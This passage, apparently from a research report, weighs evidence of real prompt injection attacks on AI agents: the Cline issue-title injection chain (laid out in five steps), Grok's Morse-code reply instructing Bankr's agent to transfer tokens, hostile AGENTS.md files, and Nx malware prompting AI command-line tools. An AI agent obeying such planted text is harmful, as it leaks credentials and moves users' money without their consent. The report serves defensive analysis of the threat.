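Phrase searches can also miss injections with unfamiliar wording. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound because their list of English phrases misses other languages, disguised text and instructions inside images. A phrase search might catch the fake DeBank page, which used the familiar order to ignore earlier directions, but it could easily miss a page that explains, in the style of technical documentation, that a licence costs $3.

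Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, first searched a month of GitHub activity for 3,721 phrases, but 116 of the 123 candidates left after filtering were false alarms. They then searched for invisible text, whatever its wording, and used AI models and a manual review to pick out the passages addressed to AI agents. This method misses attacks written in plain view. In about 143 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, they found 2,281 hidden passages addressed to agents. Two-thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents. Only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, about one in 3.3 million items. A separate search of project description pages found four more.

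These attacks were rare, but many showed more preparation than the typical payload on the open web. More than half targeted the agents that project maintainers use to sort bug reports, review code or run automated tests, and these agents often hold credentials. One in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently studied the project first. In July 2026, for example, someone filed an ordinary-looking bug report with the project behind Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. It contained an invisible comment with instructions for the project's duplicate-finding agent to copy an access token to a place where a later step might publish it. Such a payload could come from a thief or somebody hoping for a bug bounty.

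Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none worked once the researchers stripped the invisible comments from the text.

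## Attacks that caused losses

Between 2023 and 2025, the injections that made the news mostly caused embarrassment. In December 2023 a visitor got a California car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Chevrolet for $1, but he never received the car. A month later a customer got the delivery company DPD's chatbot to swear and write a poem about how useless it was. In March 2025 someone stole about $106,000 in ether from aixbt, an AI agent that posts about cryptocurrency. Its maintainer said the thief had broken into the agent's control panel and queued the payment orders there, so the theft was closer to an ordinary break-in than to an attack through planted text.

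Three attacks from 2026, one on the coding tool Cline and two on the cryptocurrency trading agent Bankr, are better candidates for stage four, an attack that caused a loss. Outsiders can reconstruct at least part of what happened in each, which they cannot do from an aggregate such as the security company CrowdStrike's count of 90 organisations.

### Cline

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, meaning a bug report or a request, in Cline's public repository. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an automated workflow in which Anthropic's Claude read and responded to each new issue. The workflow also let Claude run commands on the machine it was using, which was far more access than it needed to sort bug reports.

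The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explained how a stranger could get from the title of an issue to control of Cline's releases:

1. The attacker opens an issue. Its title mentions a tool error and says that a helper package must be installed before work can continue.
2. The workflow copies the title into Claude's prompt, and Claude installs the package. Installation automatically runs the attacker's code, so Claude has no chance to inspect it.
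3. The code tampers with a cache, a store of ready-made files that several of Cline's workflows share.
4. That night, the workflow that publishes test versions of Cline loads the tampered files. The attacker's code then copies the publishing tokens, which work like passwords for releasing software in Cline's name.
5. The attacker publishes a version of Cline. The tokens for test versions also work for official ones.

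Only steps 1 and 2 involve prompt injection. The other steps use older techniques, and Khan had already released Cacheract, a tool that automates the tampering in step 3. The injection gave a stranger with a free account a foothold inside the project's build system. Previously, an attacker would have needed another way in, such as a code contribution or a maintainer's compromised account. When Khan tried the injection on a copy of the project, Claude followed the instruction every time.

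Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private channel and by email. Khan sent another email on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January and tried again on 7 February, but received only a ticket number. On 9 February Khan published the flaw, and Cline removed the workflow the same day.

On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to have Cline credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had replaced all its credentials. But it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. That version stayed up for about eight hours.

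*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* reports roughly 4,000 downloads. The title equates downloads with machines, but npm also counts repeat and automated downloads, so fewer developers were probably affected. The release did not affect the Cline extension for code editors, which has about five million installs.

The thief probably got in through an issue title, though this has not been proven. Several of Cline's overnight runs between 31 January and 3 February had failed in a way typical of Cacheract. Someone had therefore apparently tampered with the cache about a week before Khan published, perhaps with Khan's own tool. Khan called the issue-sorting workflow the most obvious way in, but said the actual route was unclear.

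*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* is more definite. It attributes the attack to a GitHub account called "glthub-actions", a name easily mistaken for GitHub's own automation, and says that whoever ran the account found Khan's test before Khan had published anything and used the same injection. However, SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief took the token. A log of Claude obeying the attacker's issue title would settle that question, but Khan's write-up does not include one. The injection still fits the timing better than any other explanation.

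The thief's purpose is harder to explain. Apart from the version number, the only change in version 2.3.0 was an added line that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. This copy stole nothing and opened no back door. SafeDep thinks the release was a proof of concept, since the same line could have installed a program that steals passwords.

The thief's other behaviour supports this reading. If the tampering in early February yielded the tokens, the thief had about a week to push malware to the editor extension, which many users let update automatically, but Cline's audit found no unauthorised release from that period. If the thief also wrote the anonymous email, they gave Cline a week's warning that the tokens still worked, which would be strange for a profit-seeking criminal. A less innocent possibility is that the thief wanted OpenClaw on thousands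 of machines to hijack it later, since it has wide access to the computer it runs on, but there is no report of anyone trying this.

The attack reaches stage four, but the direct harm was small, and nobody is known to have made money from it.

### Grok and Bankr, 4 May 2026

Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by writing ordinary sentences to its agent, including in public posts on X. It automatically creates a wallet for any X account that interacts with it. Grok, which answers questions on X from its own account, had acquired a wallet this way, and by May the wallet held at least three billion units of a token called DRB.

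CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the theft from posts on X. The thief posted a message to Grok in Morse code. Grok published a translation as a reply, which tagged Bankr's agent and contained an instruction to send three billion DRB to the thief's wallet. Because the reply came from Grok's account, which controlled the wallet holding the tokens, Bankr's agent made the transfer.

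Grok could have treated the whole exchange as a translation exercise, without deciding to spend anything. Bankr's agent was built to obey the owner of an account. The mistake was to treat any text Grok published as an order from the wallet's owner, when anybody on X could influence what Grok published. The Morse code may have helped the instruction get past Grok's safeguards, but the thief deleted the post, and CryptoSlate could not examine its exact wording. *Encoded Prompt Injection* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Bankr's own post-mortem confirmed the attack route.

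The thief also seems to have prepared the wallet. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026), the thief first sent it a Bankr membership token, which reportedly gave the wallet wider powers to transfer funds. CryptoSlate reports instead that the thief noticed such a token already in the wallet. If the thief did send the token, they had studied Bankr's rules and knew that Grok's wallet could not yet make the payment.

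Estimates of the tokens' value range from about $155,000 to $200,000, and the recipient reportedly sold them soon afterwards. Bankr's developer later said 80% of the funds had been returned, which would leave $31,000 to $40,000 missing on the same estimates. The thief reportedly kept some of the remainder as an informal bug bounty, though the developer said the DRB community would discuss what should happen to it.

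An earlier version of Bankr's agent had a defence against this attack. It ignored all replies from Grok because the developers expected that one language model's output could be used to inject instructions into another. They left this block out when they rewrote the agent. After the theft, they added a stronger block and pointed users to existing controls, including a setting that stops the agent from acting on replies on X.

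This is the clearest stage-four case on record, since the transfer is visible on a public blockchain and the company accepted the explanation. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) also classes it as an incident in which harm occurred. But the victim was unusual, because the wallet belonged to a chatbot's account and, according to Bankr, neither its staff nor xAI's controlled it. Few thieves will find a similar sum in a wallet that nobody monitors.

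### Bankr, 20 May 2026

Sixteen days later, someone got into 14 Bankr wallets, this time belonging to customers. Bankr stopped all transactions while it investigated and promised to reimburse the victims. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* describes an exchange in which Bankr's agent told one user that two of their balances were already at zero and that confirmed transactions could not be reversed.

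Reports disagree about how much the thief took. AMBCrypto's *Bankr attack raises alarm after hackers access 14 crypto wallets* (2026) puts the victims' total losses at $150,000, whereas Cointelegraph reported losses of up to $150,000 per wallet. Addresses linked to the attacker held about $440,000, an average of $31,000 for each of the 14 wallets. This fits Cointelegraph's figure better, because some wallets could have lost $150,000 and others very little, but some of the $440,000 may have come from elsewhere.

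The cause is also less certain than in the 4 May attack. The prompt injection explanation comes from the founder of SlowMist, a company that investigates cryptocurrency thefts, but Bankr's advice to customers at the time allowed for other causes. Bankr told them to abandon the affected wallets, create new recovery phrases on a clean device and check their computers for malware, because the attacker might have obtained their private keys. An injection that only persuades an agent to send money doesn't reveal a private key. The advice may have been a precaution while Bankr worked out what had happened, but it would also make sense after an ordinary theft of keys.

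If SlowMist's founder is right about the cause, the event reaches stage four because the loss is real. Two thefts from one service in the same month are well short of stage five, repeated crime for profit. There is no evidence of a shared tool or a group that moved on to other services. The thefts were also not large by the standards of cryptocurrency crime. Halborn (2026) counted twelve hacks that month with losses above $1 million each.

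### June to December 2026

No public record clearly links losses from a theft or break-in during these months to prompt injection. Several cases come close or look similar, and some were tests.

| Case | Month | Attack or test | Did planted text steer an AI model? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miasma worm in coding projects | June | Attack | No, settings files ran commands | Not on the scale |
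| Clean-looking project that hijacks Claude Code | July | Test | Yes | 2 |
| Unclaimed names in websites' guidance for AI | August | Test | No, the text was the sites' own | Not on the scale |
| Instruction file in a Downloads folder | October | Attack | Yes, but monitoring software blocked the result | 3 |
| 42 projects with hostile instruction files | October | Attack | Not known | 3 |
| Tampered Claude Code extension | October | Attack | None reported | Not on the scale |
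| Binance theft | October | Attack | Not known | Not on the scale without further evidence |

An AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a Forever Security customer came closest to causing a loss. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex look for a file with this name in the folder where they start and follow its instructions. Programmers use it to explain how a project works. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October, reports that the customer's file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but contained an instruction to install a software package already known to be malicious. The agent tried to install it, and Forever's monitoring software stopped the installation before any code ran.

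An agent on a real customer's machine had therefore followed a hostile instruction, and something outside the model had prevented the damage. Most payloads found in the wild have achieved less. The incident still belongs at stage three, because the attacker neither gained access nor took anything.

Forever's title says that attackers are dropping such files "From the Web", but the company could not find out how this one had arrived. Its researchers showed that a web page can save an AGENTS.md file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval. When they ran the original file in an isolated system, Codex carried out the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts (*AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code*, 2026). These tests establish that the web route is possible, but not that anyone has used it. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert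 Agenten* that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents and that its article also serves as advertising.

The file may not have been an isolated attempt. Workloft's *A daily scan for poisoned agent-config files* (2026) relays a late-October report by the security company JFrog of 42 code repositories containing malicious AGENTS.md files, but names no victims.

Criminals have also used skills, add-on packages of instructions that an agent can load for a new task. In February, Levi (2026) found nine malicious skills on the marketplace ClawdHub, all from one publisher, with about 6,880 downloads. PC Gamer's *Welcome to the internet in 2026* (2026) reported that in August the company Island found thousands of malicious repositories posing as skills or other tools for agents. These were real attacks, and some of the downloads may well have led to thefts, but neither source reports any losses. A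 malicious skill can also contain ordinary malware, so a theft through one might not involve prompt injection.

Google Cloud distinguishes project files that execute from project files that instruct, and the Miasma worm used the first kind. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* (2026) explains that the worm hid the same malicious command in the settings of seven programming tools, including Claude Code, and that opening a project folder or installing its packages could be enough to run it. The attack would work even if the AI model ignored everything it read. The tampered Claude Code extension was also conventional malware, as far as is known. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the extension was in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, for about 11 hours on 29 October.

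Criminals also deceive users into giving their agents harmful instructions. Securitricks' *AMOS Stealer delivered via Cursor AI agent session* (2026) describes an attack from April in which criminals persuaded people to have their coding agents download a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. This was fraud against a person rather than prompt injection, because the instruction came from the user.

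Both tests in the table produced alarming headlines. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reported that in July Mozilla's AI security programme, 0DIN, showed that a repository with no visibly malicious code could lead Claude Code to give an attacker control of the machine. In August, researchers found 120 web domains where llms.txt, the guidance file for AI systems, referred to things that nobody had registered. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that agents inside company networks then installed the researchers' code. The installations took place on live corporate systems without the companies' knowledge, so they are unusually good evidence that such an attack would work, but the researchers only recorded them. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate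 Networks*, predicted that criminals would exploit the weakness but did not claim that they already had.

### The Binance theft

One unresolved case could change the whole record. On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, about 30,000 times the value of the tokens taken from Grok's wallet. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, issued the next day, pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop. The company's longer report, published on 3 November, also mentioned an AI tool, as Cabral (2026) noted in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*.

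According to Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, the thieves put an engineer through a fake recruitment process in September, ending with a coding assignment that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's machine and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two colleagues' computers. One of those computers held a token for deploying software inside the company, which the thieves used nine days later to send out the money.

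Binance has not explained what the AI tool did. The thieves might have planted text that the colleagues' agents later read and followed, which would be an indirect injection. Or they might have typed requests into the tool from the infected machine, as the engineer could have done, which would only be use of a stolen login. The public evidence doesn't favour either explanation. If the final investigation finds an injection, the total known losses from prompt injection will rise from a few hundred thousand dollars to more than $6 billion, although the attack would still have begun with malware from a fake job interview.

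### Open inputs, broad powers and no undo

In the attacks on Cline and on Grok's wallet, the agent read text that any stranger could write. Cline's workflow responded to every new issue, and Grok replied in public to posts on X, whereas a criminal who hides a payload on a web page has to wait for a suitable agent to visit. Cline's workflow file was also public, so an attacker could see the model, its prompt and its tools. Contestants in Gray Swan's competition had similar knowledge.

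Both agents could also do much more than their jobs required. Khan recommended limiting Claude to reading files and using a few GitHub commands when it sorted issues, which would have prevented it from installing anything. Bankr's documentation already described a read-only mode and lists of approved recipients. Either could have stopped the transfer from Grok's wallet, even if the models were no better at recognising an attack.

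The companies also could not undo what the agents had done. Bankr recovered most of the DRB only because the thief sent it back. Cline could withdraw version 2.3.0 from npm, but it could not remove OpenClaw from the computers of people who had already installed that version. A bank, by contrast, can sometimes stop or recall a suspicious payment after a hijacked agent has ordered it.

In both cases, the company also had reason to know about the weakness. Cline had Khan's report for 39 days before it acted, and then it deleted the wrong token. Bankr had built the right block but lost it in a rewrite. These attacks are good evidence of what happens when a public-facing agent has broad powers and lacks a basic safeguard, but much weaker evidence about agents whose operators respond to reports and require a person to approve payments and releases.

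## How much exploitation goes unseen, and how much is overstated

Very few known losses have a clear link to prompt injection. Part of the gap between research and crime may exist because victims don't notice the thefts or blame them on something else. But some widely repeated figures overstate exploitation by including unconfirmed losses or attacks that were not prompt injections.

### Why a victim might not notice

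A hijacked agent acts from the account it uses for its normal work, for example when it reads a malicious email and forwards a contract to a stranger. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 68% of whom said their organisation could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. At 31% of organisations, agents could run under an employee's identity, so a log might show the employee's name next to the agent's action. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

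The user probably won't see the payload either. Dziemian and colleagues point out that people usually read only an agent's final answer. Many products also show a history of the agent's actions, but it is too long and complex for most people to check. An attacker may also delete the evidence, as the thief who emptied Grok's wallet did with the Morse code post.

Email filters can also miss prompt injections. Addison (2026), in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler*, explains that they look for suspicious links, attachments and attempts to make the reader act. An email meant for an AI assistant needs none of these. It only has to reach the inbox and look unremarkable enough that the recipient doesn't delete it.

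To identify an injection afterwards, an investigator needs the text that the model read, but an audit log may record only which file the agent opened, and even that record can be missing. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes a flaw that Zack Korman, the security company's chief technology officer, reported in July 2025. If a user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the audit log showed nothing. An injected prompt could presumably have included the same request. Microsoft fixed the flaw that August, about a year after another researcher had disclosed it, and told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. Some attacks from that period may therefore be impossible to reconstruct.

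The market research company IDC (2026) wrote that there is often no record of what an agent did. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, 39% of respondents to the Aembit survey reported only logging and after-the-fact monitoring for sensitive agent actions. Neither source measures how many companies keep the text itself.

A victim who notices something wrong may blame the model instead of an attacker. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports on a survey of 445 professionals in late 2025, paid for by the agent security company Zenity. Agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations, and only 8% of respondents said this never happened. Only 16% were highly confident they could detect threats specific to agents. Where agents routinely exceed their permissions, staff may correct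 an agent's settings without looking for injected instructions.

In the same survey, 47% said they had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. In another survey, which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published five days later, 65% reported agent-related incidents. Neither figure separates attacks from accidents, so they can't be used to count prompt injections.

Reporting rules fill only part of this gap. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to tell a regulator about breaches of personal data that are likely to put people at risk. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers energy, health care and other important sectors, also requires an organisation's final report on a significant incident to include the likely root cause. But these reports go to the authorities rather than the public, and a company that mistakes an injection for a model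 error will report it as one. Small thefts may not have to be reported at all.

The best direct evidence that victims miss attacks comes from an attack that did not depend on prompt injection. In August 2025, attackers released malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software, and posted the secrets they stole on public GitHub pages. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the company contacted more than 50 major organisations affected by the attack and that the vast majority had not known they were victims.

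The attack itself was public knowledge, however. Nx users raised the alarm, and the malicious versions were available for only four hours. Most victims of an attack can be unaware of it even when others know about it. A large criminal campaign would stay hidden only if security companies and bystanders missed it too.

### What could stay hidden

When money is stolen, the victim usually complains. In February 2025 thieves took $1.46 billion in cryptocurrency, which CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) calls the largest single financial theft ever reported. No company could overlook a loss that large, and most people would notice a far smaller one in their own account.

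A thief could try to avoid complaints by keeping each theft small, like the $3 licence fee on the fake library page that Zscaler found. But collecting $1 million would take about 333,000 payments of $3. The page took card payments through Stripe, a payment company, so if even a few cardholders in a hundred disputed the charge, one seller would draw thousands of complaints. Such a scheme could earn a few thousand dollars unnoticed, but probably not millions.

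People may also notice a loss without discovering its cause, so the table treats the two separately. Its judgements are inferences from the evidence above.

| Exploitation | Would the victim notice the harm? | Would anyone identify the injection? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying emails or documents | Often not, because nothing goes missing | Only if someone kept the text and looked for it |
| Changing an assistant's recommendations | Rarely, because the answer looks normal | Perhaps, if the payload is on a public page |
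| Stealing passwords or access tokens | Not until someone uses them | Often not, because there are many other ways to steal them |
| Taking a few dollars at a time | Sometimes | More likely as complaints accumulate |
| Deleting data | Usually | Not if the victim blames the model |
| Taking large sums | Almost always | Usually after an investigation, but not always |

The first three kinds of exploitation could be common without appearing in the public record. Large thefts would be noticed if they were common, though an investigator might attribute one to the wrong cause. The Binance theft shows how that mistake could happen, since the company has confirmed the loss but not explained what its AI tool did.

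Criminals also have to make money from what they copy. If they demand a ransom for stolen documents, the victim learns of the theft. If they sell the documents, they have to advertise them to buyers, and security companies watch the forums where such sales take place. A spy can read the documents and say nothing. Undetected copying is therefore more plausible as espionage than as a large criminal business.

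Password theft through prompt injection is hard to rule out. According to CrowdStrike, intruders abused valid accounts in 35% of the cloud incidents it recorded in 2025. If prompt injection had supplied a few of those logins, the resulting break-ins would have looked much like the rest.

The web searches could not reach private email, but Darktrace, where Addison works, scans its customers' messages for text that resembles an injection. Addison reported in May 2026 that the number of customer deployments with signs of injection had risen by 90% since monitoring began in late 2025, though Darktrace could not always be sure what it had found. Addison also wrote that prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims. So attempts by email are probably increasing, but a company that sells protection against them could not point to many successes. Some successes may have gone unnoticed,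 because a filter on incoming email doesn't necessarily detect what an assistant does with it.

### The claim about 90 organisations

The most widely repeated figure for prompt injection victims grew out of CrowdStrike's work on the Nx attack. It changed meaning as it spread:

1. In its full report, CrowdStrike wrote that it had responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious Nx code. The passage is about how attackers use AI after they have broken in.
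2. In its press release of 24 February, CrowdStrike (2026) wrote that adversaries were "injecting malicious prompts into GenAI tools at more than 90 organizations".
3. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that adversaries had exploited more than 90 organisations by manipulating AI tools with malicious prompts.
4. ThreatCluster's *Prompt Injection Attacks Surge, Targeting AI Systems in 2025* (2026), a machine-written summary from June, turned this into "over 90 organizations fell victim to prompt injection attacks". It also mentioned "significant financial losses".

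In *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack, Strumpflohner explains that someone proposed a code change with commands in its title. An automated workflow passed the title to the shell, the program that runs typed commands, and the shell ran the commands in the title. The attackers used this access, which they gained without prompt injection, to steal a publishing token and release malicious versions of Nx.

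When a developer installed one of these versions, a script searched the computer for passwords and access tokens. It also looked for the command-line tools for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted any it found to list files that might be worth stealing.

The attack on Cline also appears to have started with a title on GitHub, but there Claude had to read the title and follow it. A model better at resisting injections might have protected Cline, but it would not have prevented the break-in at Nx, where no model was involved at that point.

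The 90 organisations in the Nx attack don't belong on the five-stage scale for prompt injection, because they were victims of malware that used AI. The attackers were already running code on the victim's computer, and the AI tool received their request through the same channel as its owner's. Read literally, the usual definition of prompt injection could still cover this last part of the attack, since the script gave the tool instructions that the owner did not want, but the title of Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* describes it more usefully.

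The AI tools also contributed little to the theft. Wiz found that about half of the victims had at least one installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and limits on which folders Gemini could search blocked almost a quarter of the requests to it. The AI part of the attack stole data in fewer than a quarter of cases.

The roughly 20,000 files taken in this way contained fewer than 100 different working secrets. The whole first phase of the attack exposed more than 2,000, so ordinary code was responsible for most of them. Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency, although CrowdStrike's press release mentioned commands for stealing it.

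CrowdStrike discusses prompt injection itself a few pages later, with the example of a phishing email containing hidden text meant to confuse an AI email filter. It says such techniques "have not yet demonstrated consistent effectiveness at scale". The full report gives a very different impression from the press release.

### Payments that nobody confirmed

Accounts of Zscaler's two campaigns were similarly exaggerated. Zscaler had not identified any agent that paid outside its own test, but the headline of Paganini (2026), *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, suggests that some had. SC Media wrote more carefully that the sites "attempt to manipulate AI agents".

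Rescana's *Active Exploitation Alert* went further than either. The security company wrote of "confirmed cryptocurrency payments" and said the scammer's wallet had received several payments from these campaigns, but Zscaler had not linked the wallet's payments to the campaigns. Rescana also wrote of "dozens of domains", whereas Zscaler listed 11.

An OECD database then listed the campaigns. Its entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, describes them as "resulting in financial losses" and classes them as an incident because the harm was "realized, not just potential". The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated.

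The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that can turn an exaggerated news report into an official-looking record of a loss. Software collects news stories about AI, and OpenAI models sort them into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. Another OpenAI model summarizes the top three articles. The OECD does not independently verify the articles. Based on Zscaler's evidence, the campaigns fit the OECD's definition of a hazard.

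The same method can also produce an undercount. The OECD acknowledges that its entries are probably only a subset of all incidents, and it is developing a way for people to submit others. Until then, an injection that no news outlet covers won't appear. Entries could also rise because journalists have become more interested in the subject, even if the number of attacks hasn't changed.

The AI Incident Database is often worded more cautiously. Its entry on the Copilot flaw, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*, uses "reportedly" for claims the database has not confirmed. But the database also depends on other people's accounts. One of its reports on Nx reproduces a security company's blog post, so citing both would count the same evidence twice.

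### Who produces the evidence

Most of the evidence on real attacks comes from companies that sell protection against them. These companies have a reason to publicise the threat, and Unit 42 lists four of its parent company's products in the summary at the top of its article. But they also have access to customers' computers and email that outsiders lack, so ignoring them would remove much of the best data. CrowdStrike's count of affected customers was useful, but the way its press release described those customers was a problem.

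Darktrace's "handful" of victims and CrowdStrike's doubts about effectiveness deserve extra weight because security companies benefit commercially when the threat seems serious. AI developers have the opposite incentive. Google depends less than the security companies on selling defences against injection, but it sells AI agents and benefits if customers think they are safe.

Some evidence is easier to check. Anyone can repeat Khodayari and colleagues' search of Common Crawl because the archive is public. A blockchain records transfers of money but not the reasons for them. Staff from the British and American governments' AI institutes helped write the competition paper by Dziemian and colleagues, but the paper includes no count of crimes.

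Victims can also publish their own investigations. Strumpflohner explained how the attackers got into Nx and admitted the mistakes that let them in, which is more useful than another estimate of how many organisations the attack affected. There is little comparable evidence for injections that copy data from private mailboxes and company files, because a company that never notices the theft cannot investigate it.

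## What an attack costs and earns

Criminals who steal for a living pay for every attempt, including the ones that fail. Thefts through prompt injection may therefore be rare because the average attempt earns too little, even if a successful one could earn a lot. A rough calculation can test this explanation, although several of the numbers are guesses.

Expected profit = (N × a × s × V × k) − C − P

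The part in brackets is the criminal's expected income. The last column of the table shows how each term applies to the scam Zscaler found, in which a fake library page contains instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence.

| Term | Meaning | Value for the $3 licence |
|---|---|---|
| N | Agents reached | 1,000 visits (assumption) |
| a | Share of those agents able to perform the harmful act | 10% have payment tools they can use freely (assumption) |
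| s | Attack success rate among the agents that are able | 4 in 26, from Zscaler's test |
| V | Amount taken each time | $3, the scammer's price |
| k | Share kept after refunds, reversed payments and frozen accounts | 100% (assumption) |
| C | Cost of building the attack, placing it where agents will read it and maintaining it | Unknown |
| P | Expected penalty: the chance of getting caught multiplied by what that would cost the criminal | Unknown |

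### A thousand visits for $46

With these values, the income is 1,000 × 0.10 × 4/26 × $3 × 1, or about $46. Roughly 15 agents pay, and the scammer earns less than five cents per visit before costs. Proofpoint found underground sellers charging from around $150 a month for tools such as a malicious web page generator. A scammer who rented one at that price would need about 3,250 agent visits a month to break even. Earning $1 million would take nearly 22 million visits, a large number for a nonexistent Python library.

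Four of the 26 models paid, but the real success rate could be very different because this count gives every model the same weight, however many people use it. The rate would be close to zero if hardly any agents with payment tools run on those four models, but it could be higher than 15% if one of the four is popular with such agents. Zscaler also did not report how often each model paid when the test was repeated, so a model counted as paying may do so only rarely. The test's permissive set-up also made payment easier than it would be in a more cautious product.

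The models Khodayari and colleagues tested followed a much lower share, 1.6%, of the injections in web pages they had to summarise. At that rate, the thousand visits would bring in $4.80. Those injections were mostly cruder than the licence scam, so 1.6% may be too low for this page. The assumption that 10% of the agents can pay is even less certain, and the figure is probably too high for coding agents, which seldom need a payment card.

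The terms multiply, so doubling any one of them doubles the income. But the success rate can grow at most 6.5 times before it reaches 100%, and the share of agents able to pay can grow at most tenfold. Even if both reached 100%, a thousand visits would bring in only $3,000. The amount taken is the most important term because it has no such limit.

Asking for more money lowers a, s and k, though. Someone who lets an agent spend $3 may want to approve a $3,000 payment themselves, a model is more likely to flag the larger sum as suspicious, and a victim is more likely to notice it and complain. To steal more without lowering a, s and k, a scammer has to find an agent with access to a lot of money and few controls.

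### One rich target

The Grok account's wallet was such a target. The thief needed to reach only one agent, Bankr's, and get it to obey once. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* also reports that the thief supplied the wallet's membership token. If so, the thief spent a little to make sure the agent was able to pay.

If the thief kept 20% of the money, the income was $31,000 to $40,000. The licence scam would need roughly 670,000 to 870,000 visits to earn as much. The thief could not have known beforehand that the trick would work, but even a one-in-ten chance would have given an expected income of $3,100 to $4,000, which is attractive if the attack needed only a membership token and some posts on X.

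The 20% is a poor guide to what the next thief would keep. CryptoSlate points out that nobody can simply reverse a cryptocurrency transfer, so getting the money back depends on the recipient, public pressure or the police. According to TodayOnChain, a group representing holders of the token said the thief offered to return money only after members of the community obtained the thief's personal details. If that is right, the thief lost most of the money by failing to stay anonymous, and a more careful thief might have kept nearly all of it.

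Even the highest estimates for the two Bankr thefts in May 2026, about $640,000 combined, are small beside other cryptocurrency thefts. In April 2026, attackers took $285 million from Drift Protocol and $293 million from Kelp DAO, according to AMBCrypto. Each of those sums is more than 400 times the Bankr total. A thief with the skills to attack large cryptocurrency services has little financial reason to spend time on agents' wallets, unless those wallets are much easier to rob.

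### What criminals already earn

Most criminals don't have those skills, and for them the alternative to prompt injection is ordinary online fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) collects complaints from victims, mostly in the United States, who reported losses of $20.9 billion for 2025. The averages below are the reported losses divided by the number of complaints.

| Crime | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
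|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud by impersonation | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Account takeover | About 4,700 | $360 million | $77,000 |
| Malware | 893 | $19 million | $22,000 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |

In the fraud the FBI calls business email compromise, a criminal poses as someone the victim expects to pay. In one case from August 2025, people buying a home sent more than $449,000 to the wrong account after receiving an email that appeared to come from their lawyers. The average loss from this kind of fraud equals the income from about 2.7 million visits to the licence page.

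These averages correspond to V, the amount taken, and leave out failed attempts. They also measure what victims lost, which can be more than the criminals kept. In 3,900 cases from 2025, the FBI asked banks to freeze stolen money, and the banks froze $679 million (58%) of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take, so the criminals kept at most 42%. The share they keep across all fraud is probably higher, because the FBI can only try this when it hears of a theft in time. With an average loss of $123,000, criminals can still profit even if many attempts fail and banks freeze some of the money.

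The phishing average is low partly because phishing is often the first step in another crime. A victim who loses a password to a fake login page may report the later theft as an account takeover. The FBI says its ransomware figure is also too low, because some victims don't report how much they lost and the figure usually leaves out lost business and repairs.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, has a better measure of what ransomware gangs earn. In *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026), it traced about $820 million in ransoms for 2025, 8% less than the year before. Perhaps only 28% of victims paid, but the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556.

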